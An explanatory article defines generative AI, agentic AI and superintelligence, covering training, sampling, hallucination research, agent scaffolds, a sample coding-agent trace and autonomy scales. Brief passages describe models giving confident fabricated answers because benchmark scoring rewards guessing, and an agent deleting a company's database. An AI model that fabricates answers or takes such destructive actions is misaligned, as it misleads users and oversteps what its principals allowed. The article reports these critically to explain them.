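# Generative AI, agentic AI and artificial superintelligence: what each term means, and how speculative superintelligence remains

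## Three terms that answer three different questions

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work people normally do by thinking, such as recognising a face or translating a letter. Generative AI makes new content, such as text and pictures. Agentic AI works towards a goal by taking actions. Artificial superintelligence would outperform the best humans at virtually all cognitive work, and nobody has built it. Companies, newspapers and governments now use these three terms side by side, often as if they named successive generations of one product.

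The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the term "AI" as a moving target. It once meant symbolic AI, programs that follow hand-written rules of logic. Later it meant machine learning, then generative AI, then agentic AI, and some people now use it for superintelligence. Today's systems share no single design, but according to the report, they all learn from data.

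### Models, training and products

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into the word "cat". Almost all the important models today are neural networks, which consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the arithmetic that combines them with the input. Training, a process of trial and adjustment, sets the weights; nobody writes them by hand. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building superintelligence, explains training with the photograph example. The network outputs a probability for each possible label, a score reflects how much probability went to the correct one, and the training program slightly adjusts the weights so that the correct label gets more next time. It repeats this a huge number of times. Aguirre puts the training of the large models of early 2025 at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ arithmetic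 operations, which would take the whole human population around a billion years at one calculation per person every five seconds.

Running a model, which specialists call "inference", means applying the finished weights to a new input. This normally leaves the weights unchanged, so a chatbot can adapt to what a user typed five minutes ago without learning anything lasting. IBM draws this distinction in *Agentic AI vs. generative AI*, a guide for business customers.

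A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text. It processes text as tokens, pieces often shorter than a word, and generates its answer one token at a time. Developers can also split images and sound into tokens, so many of these models now handle those too.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. One of them, GPQA Diamond, consists of doctoral-level science questions. According to Aguirre, human experts score 70% on average, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 56% and its o3 scores 88%. Those models are old by now, but their scores illustrate how a benchmark compares performance on the same questions. It doesn't measure how well a model handles work outside that set.

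A model is also different from the product that people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that OpenAI makes by putting a chat window, stored conversations and various tools around a model, which it replaces from time to time. The ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act is called a scaffold. The same model can be used in one product that only chats and in another that edits files on a computer. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI agents, follows this distinction by listing agentic systems but not the language models themselves.

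The product can also limit what people get from the model. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) give the example of DALL-E 2, an early OpenAI image generator, in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper on how to grade AI systems. They rated its pictures above what most people can draw, but thought the system might perform a full grade lower for ordinary users, because good pictures required such skilful instructions that there was a marketplace for them.

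### What it produces, what it does, how good it is

"Generative" describes what a system produces, "agentic" describes what it does, and "superintelligent" describes how capable it is. Knowing whether a system is generative doesn't settle whether it is agentic, much as knowing whether a car is electric doesn't settle whether it is fast, since some cars are both and many are neither.

Researchers had reasons to separate these ideas before the business press picked up the terms. Morris and colleagues grade a system's performance, from no AI to better than every human, and separately classify the system as narrow or general. They rate autonomy on its own scale, from "AI as a Tool" to "AI as an Agent", because designers may choose to give a very capable system very little freedom to act.

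Morris and colleagues do connect the scales, since greater capability makes greater autonomy workable. In 2023 they guessed that fully autonomous personal assistants would probably have to wait for general AI at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults. That guess now looks too cautious about how soon people would let AI act for them. The AI Agent Index (2025) describes browser agents that already operated websites on a user's behalf with limited human intervention. This doesn't refute the guess, because Morris and colleagues had in mind a more trustworthy agent that knows when to consult a person. But AI that can act for users has clearly arrived well before AI that excels at everything.

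Six systems show how the properties come apart.

| System | Generative: does it produce new content? | Agentic: does it pursue a goal through a series of actions? | Superintelligent: does it outperform the best humans at virtually all cognitive work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No | No | No |
| Chess engine | No | Only on the board | No, though superhuman at chess |
| Image generator | Yes | No | No |
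| Chatbot that only answers | Yes | No | No |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Imagined superintelligence that only answers questions | Yes | No | Yes |

The spam filter labels each email as spam or not spam. It doesn't write anything, and a fixed rule moves the spam to the junk folder.

The chess engine in the table is superhuman at its task, but it is neither generative nor a superintelligence. Stockfish, a free program, searches through possible continuations and scores the positions they lead to. It contains no generative model, yet Morris and colleagues place it in their top grade for narrow systems, above every human player. During a game it picks a move, receives the reply and picks again, always aiming to win, so a strict reader could call it agentic. But as Aguirre observes, while a top chess program may play moves that no human could predict, it will not generally do anything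 except play chess. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, likewise rejects the term superintelligence for AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

An image generator turns a description into a picture and then stops. A chatbot that only answers likewise produces text and then stops. The chatbot covers far more subjects than the image generator, but breadth alone doesn't make it better than the best humans in all of them.

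The coding agent gets a second "yes" because it keeps working after its first output. IBM describes such a system as analysing the requirements, writing code, running tests, finding the errors and revising its work before a developer looks at the result. The agent may use the same model as the chatbot. They differ mostly in the scaffold, and partly in extra training that makes the model better at using tools.

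The last system is hypothetical. It would answer any question better than the leading experts could, then wait for the next one. It would be generative because its answers would be new text, but not agentic because it would take no steps of its own. One can reasonably doubt that anybody could restrict so capable a system to answering questions, or would want to. Its influence could also be large, because people would act on its answers. Still, the idea of a superintelligent system that isn't agentic is coherent, so a definition of superintelligence that implicitly includes agency adds a requirement to the term.

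Real products don't always fit the table's yes-or-no categories. Many commercial chatbots now search the web or run small programs, which is why the table specifies one that only answers. The AI Agent Index puts chat-based agents at levels 1 to 3 on a five-level scale of autonomy and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. Makers of business agents design them for level 1 or 2, but customers then deploy them at levels 3 to 5, so what a system does can depend on who has set it up.

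### The ladder, and where it misleads

People usually place artificial general intelligence (AGI) between agentic AI and superintelligence. AGI roughly means AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive work, but definitions differ, and according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) the term often serves as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable AI.

With AGI placed between agentic AI and artificial superintelligence (ASI), the terms form a sequence that starts with generative AI. *Stop confusing agentic AI with generative AI!* (HFS Research, 2026) presents this sequence to business readers and dates each stage. It lists software that follows fixed office routines at 2010, generative AI at 2022, agentic AI at 2025, AGI at 2026 and ASI at 2029. The first three dates refer to products that companies can buy. The last two are expectations about things that did not exist when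 the firm wrote the list, yet all five appear in the same form, as stages of one continuum.

AI companies have also proposed scales of AI progress. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had shared five levels with its staff: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. Fortune (2024) asked where AGI belonged on this scale. A slightly deeper problem is that the levels describe different things. "Chatbot" names a form of product, "reasoner" a degree of skill and "agent" a way of operating. A company can sensibly use such a list to plan its work, but the list is a poor guide to the order in which AI must develop.

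The ladder is right in one respect, since most of today's agents run on generative models. IBM illustrates the usual arrangement with a company event, for which a generative model drafts the agenda and invitations, while the agentic layer around it checks calendars, reserves a room, tracks replies and changes the plan when schedules move. According to the *2025 AI Agent Index*, nearly all of the 30 agents in the catalogue rely on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. An improvement in one of those families can therefore improve many agents at once.

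One stage does not automatically lead to the next. Generative models became agents only after developers connected tools, added memory, wrote the loop and retrained the models to use these additions. The chess engine does not fit this sequence, since it reached superhuman skill in its field without passing through the generative stage.

The step from agents to AGI is harder to judge, because a scaffold can improve a system's reasoning as well as let a model act. Aguirre gives the example of a system that answers a mathematics question by generating several possible solutions, having another copy of the model check each one, and having yet another copy combine the results into a clear explanation. This works better than a single pass, which can fairly be counted as evidence that better agents will lead to AGI. But it is still unclear whether such gains will spread to most cognitive work or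 stay concentrated in problems where checking is easy.

Shimabukuro, who favors the ladder and wrote his account of it with help from an AI model, concedes that the rungs are "dependencies, not a guaranteed sequence". He cites a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is decent evidence that most of those researchers did not think progress up the ladder was automatic, but weak evidence about whether AGI is close. The survey collected opinions, the field has moved a long way since 2025, and the question covered only scaling, which is just part of what developers do.

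Genewein and colleagues describe four routes by which AGI might lead to ASI: making the systems bigger, finding new kinds of AI, combining very many AI systems into collectives, and using AI to improve AI. They also discuss the obstacles that could slow each route. They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least once many systems work together, but they expect the timing and height of any plateau to remain hard to predict. Their case for continued progress rests on computing power, money and research, so reaching AGI would not automatically lead to ASI.

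Generative AI models produce new text, images, sound, video or code resembling the data they learned from. Agentic AI systems pursue a goal over several steps by choosing actions, receiving the results and choosing again. Artificial superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would greatly outperform the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

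## Generative AI: models that produce new content

Statisticians treat a large collection of texts or pictures as a sample from a probability distribution, a rule that gives every possible text or picture a probability. A generative model approximates that distribution well enough that a computer can use the model to draw new samples. A model of cat photographs gives high probability to arrangements of pixels that look like cats and almost none to random static, so a sample from it will look like a cat, though usually not like any particular cat in the training set.

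A discriminative model only predicts a label for an input. If x is a picture and y is the label "cat" or "dog", it learns p(y | x), the probability of the label given the picture. A generative model learns p(x), the probability of the picture itself, or p(x | y) if users can choose the label. A typical spam filter is discriminative. It learns only what separates spam from other mail, and a few telltale words may be enough for that.

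Generative models can also do the job of a discriminative model. Given one model of cat pictures and another of dog pictures, a program can compare the probabilities they assign to a new photograph, adjust for how common cats and dogs are, and pick the more likely label. The reverse doesn't work, because the boundary between cats and dogs doesn't provide enough information to draw either animal.

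Generative models make predictions, as traditional AI models do, but they predict the data itself rather than a label. A language model, for example, writes only by predicting text. Business guides tend to use a simpler distinction, which is fine as a first approximation. IBM contrasts traditional AI, which recognises patterns and makes predictions, with generative AI, which creates content.

### How a language model writes

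There are far too many possible texts to list with a probability beside each. Language models get around this by splitting the probability of a text into one factor per token:

p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The first factor is the probability of the first token, the second is the probability of the second token given the first, and so on. The formula is exact for any probability distribution over texts. A model that gave the correct probability for every next token would therefore also give the correct probability for every text.

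In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network learns much as it would from labelled photographs, except that the answers come from the text itself. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.4 for a probability of 0.67 and about 2.4 for a probability of 0.09.

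Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model has only three tokens to choose from, each a whole city name. (Real vocabularies are vastly larger.) In this invented example, the network gives Canberra a score of 2, Sydney 1 and Melbourne 0. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all three. The results are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so Canberra's probability is 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67.

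Developers can divide all the scores by a number called the temperature before this step. The lower the temperature, the wider the gaps between the tokens' scores.

| Token | Score | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

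The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the network on the longer text to pick the next one, repeating these steps until the model produces a marker that ends the answer or the text reaches a length limit. The random choice is one reason the same question can get different answers.

In this example, the model ranks the right city first, but a third of its answers are wrong at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature makes the model choose the top-scoring city more often, which reduces errors here but would increase them if Sydney had the top score.

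### Pictures from noise

Many image generators use a method called diffusion instead. A draft amendment to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), an international vocabulary standard, describes a forward process that adds random noise to data, a reverse process that tries to remove it, and a procedure for sampling. During training, a program adds known amounts of noise to real pictures, at every level from a light speckle to pure static, and has the network estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure static, has the network estimate the noise, removes some of it, and repeats until a clean image is left. If the training pictures came with captions, the network can also take a caption as input, which is how a written prompt steers the result. Different static leads to a different picture.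 The finished images are approximately new samples from the distribution of the training images, so a diffusion model is generative in the statistical sense even though it doesn't work token by token.

### What later training adds

A language model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, continues the text it is given. Given "How do I boil an egg?", it might continue with four more cooking questions, because many web pages look like that. To turn it into a useful assistant, developers first train it on instructions paired with good responses, still using next-token prediction.

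Next, people compare pairs of responses and mark the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its responses higher scores. Specialists call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that sets standards for AI policy, uses ChatGPT as an example of a system whose objectives came partly from imitating human text and partly from this kind of feedback, rather than from explicit programming.

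Developers have since added reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass a set of tests. The model generates many attempts at each problem, a grading program marks them, and the training program makes the token sequences in the successful attempts more probable. Nobody has to demonstrate the solution or read the attempts. Models trained this way, such as OpenAI's o3, are called reasoning models. They learned to write out long working before answering, in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes start again, because attempts with such working were more often correct. The University of Alaska's *Understanding GenAI Concepts*, an introduction for staff and students, lists longer waits and more computing for each answer as drawbacks. It is disputed how far the gains extend to work that no program can grade.

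The technical definition's phrase "resembling the data it learned from" describes a base model better than a finished assistant. A base model approximates the distribution of its training text, but this later training makes the assistant give extra probability to text that scores well, which can include solutions that nobody had written down before. The assistant is still generative, since it gives a probability to every possible continuation and the software samples from those probabilities.

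### "It only predicts the next word"

The common remark that a language model just predicts the next word correctly describes the output step, except that models predict tokens, which are not always whole words. But it establishes very little about what models can do. Before the network outputs its scores for possible next tokens, it can carry out any computation that its size and weights allow, and some next tokens are hard to predict. For example, the text "37 × 43 =" has one correct continuation, 1,591. A model that gets such products right for a great many pairs of numbers it never saw in training must be doing something equivalent to multiplication.

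Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that any distribution over whole texts, whether shopping lists or proofs by the world's best mathematicians, can be rewritten as a set of next-token probabilities. This is the product formula read in the other direction. They argue that, from a purely statistical point of view, producing one token at a time matters no more than people speaking one word at a time.

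They make this argument "ignoring computation", which is a real qualification because a network can do only a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, and some problems need more. Reasoning models get around part of this limit because each token they write becomes input for the next. Writing a long derivation thus lets the model do more arithmetic in total and keep intermediate results, much as paper helps a person with long division.

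So the output format doesn't prevent a model from computing something difficult, but whether a particular model does so has to be tested, and models can fail even simple tasks. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten separate trials it answered 2 or 3, although the correct answer is 1. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed similarly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. Next-token prediction didn't prevent any of these models from outputting "1". They probably failed partly because models receive text in tokens, which can hide the individual letters.

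### Why models produce fabricated answers

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and without any sign of doubt. Most people call this hallucination. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the US standards agency's guide to the risks of generative AI, uses the word "confabulation" and notes that some commenters object to "hallucination" because it makes the software sound human.

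Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three wrong titles, each with a wrong year. The tests date from May 2025, and a few questions about one computer scientist can't give an error rate for language models in general. But the birthday test does show the characteristic failure, which is to give a precise wrong answer even when the instructions allow the model not to answer.

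Their explanation starts with pretraining. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true and half are plausible errors, and use the language model to sort them, accepting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If the model sorts badly, it must be giving too much probability to false statements, and it will produce some of them when the software samples from it. Kalai and colleagues turn this into an inequality:

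error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are at the threshold. They argue that pretraining tends to keep δ small. For birthdays the middle term is small too, because every person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that was missing from its training text. Classifying statements about such birthdays as valid or wrong is therefore close to guessing, with an error rate near one half, and the inequality then puts the error rate for generated answers close to 100%.

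The same analysis gives the rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should fabricate at least 20% of the birthdays it is asked about. The number of facts that appear only once helps estimate how many never appear, just as a birdwatcher who keeps seeing species for the first time can infer that many remain unseen.

This doesn't prove that every language model must make errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model makes none if it always outputs "I don't know" or only repeats error-free training documents, but both are useless as models of language. The errors come from fitting a rich distribution with limited data, and the proof doesn't depend on next-token prediction. NIST also attributes confabulation to the way generative models approximate their training data, but it uses next-token prediction as its example, which could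 lead readers to think that method is to blame.

Later training could in principle teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of how models are graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right is then worth 0.2 points on average, while abstaining is worth 0. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when uncertain, and developers compete on these scores. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and abstaining would score higher. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks because they don't think a few extra tests for hallucination would outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

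Training on human feedback can either encourage or reduce fabrication. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate responses often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns that preference. But Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which training on feedback reduced fabrications, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Both findings can be true, because a rater will probably recognise a famous myth but is much less likely to notice an invented date of birth.

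Some researchers argue that fabrication can't be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of it on all inputs. The result is weaker than it sounds, because it counts any mismatch between the model's output and the true answer as a hallucination, apparently including "I don't know", and because it doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter one. The paper also cites evidence on the other side, from Kadavath and colleagues, that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. These models therefore already contain some of the information they would need to abstain.

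Developers can also have the software look up relevant documents and add them to the prompt, which helps reduce hallucinations, according to the ISO/IEC draft. This is only a partial remedy, and Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models that search.

### Where official definitions differ

NIST takes its definition from a US executive order, under which generative models produce synthetic content by imitating the structure and characteristics of their "input data". This is close to the statistical definition if "input data" mainly means training data. NIST's guide focuses mainly on generative foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and usable for many purposes. A small network that draws only handwritten digits meets the definition, but most of the guide doesn't cover such models.

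The OECD's *Generative AI Issues* describes generative AI as a class of machine learning that can create new content, and does not mention imitating data. When the OECD revised its definition of an AI system, it added "content" to a list of outputs that already included predictions, recommendations and decisions. It acknowledged that content is technically a subset of those outputs, but wanted to make clear that the definition covered generative AI.

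The ISO/IEC draft, which is not yet an adopted standard, defines a generative system as one whose aim is to generate new content. It counts new ways of expressing existing information as new content, so a translation or summary qualifies even if every fact in it was in the original.

European Union law covers a narrower range of content because its purpose is to help people tell synthetic content from other material. Article 50(2) of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers to mark synthetic content in a form that software can detect. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, limit this duty to audio, images, video and text. They exclude source code, even when it contains comments in ordinary English, as well as single words, data labels and messages that pass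 only between machines. The ISO/IEC draft lists code among its examples of generated content, so a model that writes only software is generative even though the marking rule does not cover its code.

The EU has a separate test for which models count as general-purpose. According to the European Commission, a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. That threshold is a hundredth to a thousandth of Aguirre's estimate for the large models of early 2025, so the test covers many models that were never near the frontier.

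### Three hard cases

Suppose a company asks a large language model whether an email is spam, and the model answers with one word. The model still gives every possible next token a probability, as it does when writing longer text, and the software compares the probabilities of "spam" and "legitimate". ISO/IEC lists classification among the normal uses of a large language model, and notes that applications of foundation models don't necessarily involve generative AI. It is therefore sensible to call the model generative but not this use of it. The European Commission reaches much the same practical result, since a single word doesn't need to be marked as AI-generated.

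AlphaFold 3, a 2024 version of Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, is harder to classify. Given a protein's chemical sequence, it uses diffusion, starting from randomly placed atoms and removing the noise until a structure is left. It is generative in the technical sense because it samples structures from a distribution that depends on the sequence. But its users want the protein's real shape, not an original one. The earlier AlphaFold 2 did the same job without being generative, because it predicted the shape directly, without diffusion.

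Official definitions don't fully settle whether AlphaFold 3 counts as generative AI. The OECD counts creating molecular structures for new drugs as a use of generative AI, but designing a molecule is different from predicting the shape of an existing one. The EU's marking rule probably doesn't cover a file of atomic coordinates, since the guidelines exempt even the point clouds that software uses to build three-dimensional images. It seems best to call AlphaFold 3 a generative model used for prediction, without suggesting that it invents proteins.

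The last case is a reasoning model that works on a mathematics problem for several minutes, abandons two approaches and then prints a proof, without using any tools. It is certainly generative, and the model produces its working through the same sampling process as the proof. However, when an AI agent produces such working, the European Commission regards it as an intermediate step that legally needs no marking, while text the agent generates for people to read must be marked.

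On the definition used here, the model is generative but not agentic, however long it takes to answer. Its steps and changes of plan make it look agentic, and one could call each line of working an action, but it gets back only its own text. It never has to respond to the result of something it did in the world, such as a website loading, a test failing or another person replying.

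## Agentic AI: systems that pursue goals by taking actions

Computer scientists wrote about agents for decades before anyone built one from a language model. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. This definition is wide enough to include a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off.

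Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare this definition with six later ones, several of which are stricter. Franklin and Graesser (1997) require the system to pursue an agenda over time, acting in ways that affect what it senses later. Shavit and colleagues (2023) require actions that consistently help to achieve goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. A thermostat fails that last condition because its manufacturer specified its behaviour in advance.

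*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) traces an early wave of excitement about software agents to the late twentieth century. It cites a 1995 paper by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who distinguished a weak sense of "agent" from a strong one. In the weak sense, an agent is a program that works without direct human intervention, interacts with other agents or people, responds to changes around it and takes the initiative in pursuing its goals. The strong sense adds mental notions such as belief and intention.

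Agentic AI needs only the weak sense. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 30 agents, uses words like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes, without attributing intentions or consciousness to the software.

### Turning a language model into an agent

A language model on its own turns text into more text. Developers make it an agent by adding a goal, tools, memory and a stopping rule. Software called a scaffold connects these to the model.

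The goal is usually a written instruction from the user. The scaffold puts it into the model's input, along with standing rules from the developer and a list of the available tools that describes what each one does and how to request it. A tool is an ordinary program, such as a search engine, a file editor or a payment service.

To use a tool, the model outputs a request in the agreed format. The scaffold, not the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input before the next run. Developers can therefore build controls into the scaffold, which can refuse a request, record it or wait for a person to approve it. Many tools now use a shared format called the Model Context Protocol, which lets an agent from one company work with software from another. Staufer and colleagues found support for it in 20 of the 30 agents they studied.

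The simplest form of memory is the record of the work so far, which the scaffold feeds back to the model at every step. The model's weights don't change during the task, so without this record it would have to start over each time. The input has a maximum length, so on long tasks the scaffold may summarize older parts of the record or give the agent a file for notes. If the summary leaves out a detail that matters later, the agent has to find it again or work without it.

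Finally, something has to end the loop. Usually the model ends it by outputting a final answer instead of a tool request, but scaffolds can also limit steps, time or money, and a user may be able to stop the agent. An agent without such a limit can keep searching for the same document indefinitely.

### One task as a trace

The usual pattern for this loop comes from *ReAct* (2022), whose name combines reasoning and acting. *ReAct* adds writing text to the set of actions an agent can take. At each step, the model can either act on its environment or write a passage of text, called a thought. A thought doesn't change the environment, but it stays in the model's input and influences what the model outputs next.

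Suppose a library's software charges a late fee for books returned on their due date, and the librarian asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent's trace might look like this.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fee calculation is probably wrong, so find it. | Search the project for "fee". | Two files match, one with the calculation and one with its tests. |
| 2 | Read the calculation. | Open the first file. | The program counts days overdue as return date minus due date, plus one. |
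| 3 | The "plus one" could be the cause. Reproduce the problem before changing anything. | Add a test for a book returned on its due date, and run all the tests. | The new test fails, with a charge for one day. The other 14 pass. |
| 4 | Remove the "plus one". | Edit the file and run the tests again. | The new test passes, but an old one now fails, because reminder emails go out a day late. |
| 5 | The reminders use the same count and relied on the mistake. Adjust them too. | Edit the reminder code and run the tests again. | All 15 tests pass. |
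| 6 | Nothing is left to fix. | Output a summary and make no further tool request. | The scaffold ends the loop and shows the changes to the librarian. |

A reasoning model without tools could have found the "plus one" if somebody had pasted the code into its input. But it would not have received the observation in step 4, which came from running the changed program and led to a repair that was not part of the original request.

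It is less clear how much the written thoughts contribute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested them in AlfWorld, a text game about household tasks. The original method put a few worked examples in the prompt. The study found that success depended on how closely those examples resembled the new task, rather than on alternating thoughts with actions or on the content of the thoughts. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms affected the results.

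This criticism is a good reason not to treat a thought as a reliable explanation of the action that follows it. It is a weak objection to the loop itself, since an agent needs observations however it chooses its next action. It also concerns models that imitate a few examples in a prompt, and developers have since trained models directly to use tools. *ReAct* already included initial experiments with such training.

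### Degrees of agency

The library agent depends on people for some things but not others, so a yes or no describes it badly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions.

Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. At level 1 a system carries out a single automated task, at level 3 it does most tasks independently but needs a person for critical decisions, and at level 5 it performs all tasks without oversight. Efficacy is the power to affect the environment, and it depends on both how much the system can change and where it acts. The same limited set of actions scores 1 in a simulation, 2 where people must carry out the system's suggestions, and 3 in the physical world.

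Goal complexity ranges from one simple aim, pursued directly, to goals that the system must split into many subgoals, which it has to order and trade off against each other. At level 5, the system can also generate its own goals. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, from a single game to all human cognitive work.

These scores can differ widely within one system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a Waymo self-driving car 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but only 2 for generality, because it only drives. AlphaGo gets 3 for autonomy and 1 for efficacy, because its actions affect only the Go board.

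Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead define five levels by the user's role. They imagine one agent, with the same model and tools at every level, being asked to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 1 the user is an operator who plans the research while the agent suggests search terms. At level 2 the user is a collaborator who divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. At level 3 the user is a consultant who comments on the plan but can't take control. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it needs something like a password or consent to a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

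The two scales give quite different pictures of three familiar kinds of system.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | User's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that only answers | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1, operator |
| Fixed workflow that sorts incoming emails and logs them | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5, observer |
| Coding agent | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4, approver |

The chatbot's first four scores are the ones Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5. The coding agent's first four scores match theirs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, except for generality, which is lower because the agent is limited to programming. The rest of the table is based on the published descriptions of each level. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both old, and a current coding agent might well score 4 for autonomy.

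The email workflow has the lowest autonomy on one scale and the highest on the other because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider how much a system can do independently, while Feng and colleagues consider how much the user takes part. Feng and colleagues give the example of a program that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision.

The same difference explains an apparent disagreement about whether fully autonomous agents exist. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that none are in operation yet, while Staufer and colleagues put Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, at levels 4 to 5. Comet can finish a task without consulting its user, but nobody claims it can perform all tasks without oversight.

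The efficacy scale has no category that fits many current agents. In its "mediated" environments, people carry out the system's suggestions, and its "physical" environments contain tangible objects. An agent that deletes a company's database fits neither description, yet the damage may be permanent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel handle this case by scoring Claude as mainly mediated with some direct influence, which seems too low for an agent with access to important systems.

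Feng and colleagues, like Morris and colleagues, treat autonomy as the designer's decision, separate from capability. They add that even a weak agent can run unattended on simple tasks. To measure autonomy, they propose that testers first let the agent work alone, then gradually add help from a user until its success rate passes a chosen threshold. The amount of help it needed determines its autonomy level. But a more capable agent will need less help, so the test partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate from autonomy.

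### Workflows and agents

In December 2024, Anthropic published advice for developers that distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, language models carry out a sequence of steps that the developer wrote in advance, while in an agent, the model directs the process and chooses which tools to use.

In the email workflow, one model might choose a category for each message, another might write a one-line summary, and an ordinary program might save both. The models produce all the text, but the developer has already decided what happens at each step. The library agent was not instructed to look at reminder emails, but edited them because of the test results.

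Workflows are often the better choice because developers can predict their cost and test each step separately, whereas an agent may take a different route every time. Anthropic reported that the most successful teams it had worked with used simple, composable patterns rather than complex frameworks. That is one company's experience with its customers, but advice to keep things simple probably doesn't help Anthropic sell more access to its models.

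Anthropic calls both fixed workflows and agents "agentic systems". But if agentic AI means AI that chooses actions based on the results of earlier ones, a fixed workflow barely qualifies, no matter how many models it contains. Many products combine the two, for example by using an agent for one difficult step in a fixed sequence.

Anthropic's distinction is useful partly because it is explicit. In 1995, Wooldridge and Jennings worried that "agent" might become a noise word. Three decades later, the programmer Simon Willison complained in *Building effective agents* that most people who use the term assume everyone else shares their definition, and he praised Anthropic for stating its definition and keeping to it.

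### Do "AI agent" and "agentic AI" differ?

Some researchers use "AI agent" for a single system and "agentic AI" for several agents that work together. The French research institute Inria (2026) lists autonomy in achieving a goal and "orchestrated multi-agent collaboration" among the main characteristics of agentic AI. It cites a 2025 taxonomy by Sapkota and colleagues whose title contrasts the two terms.

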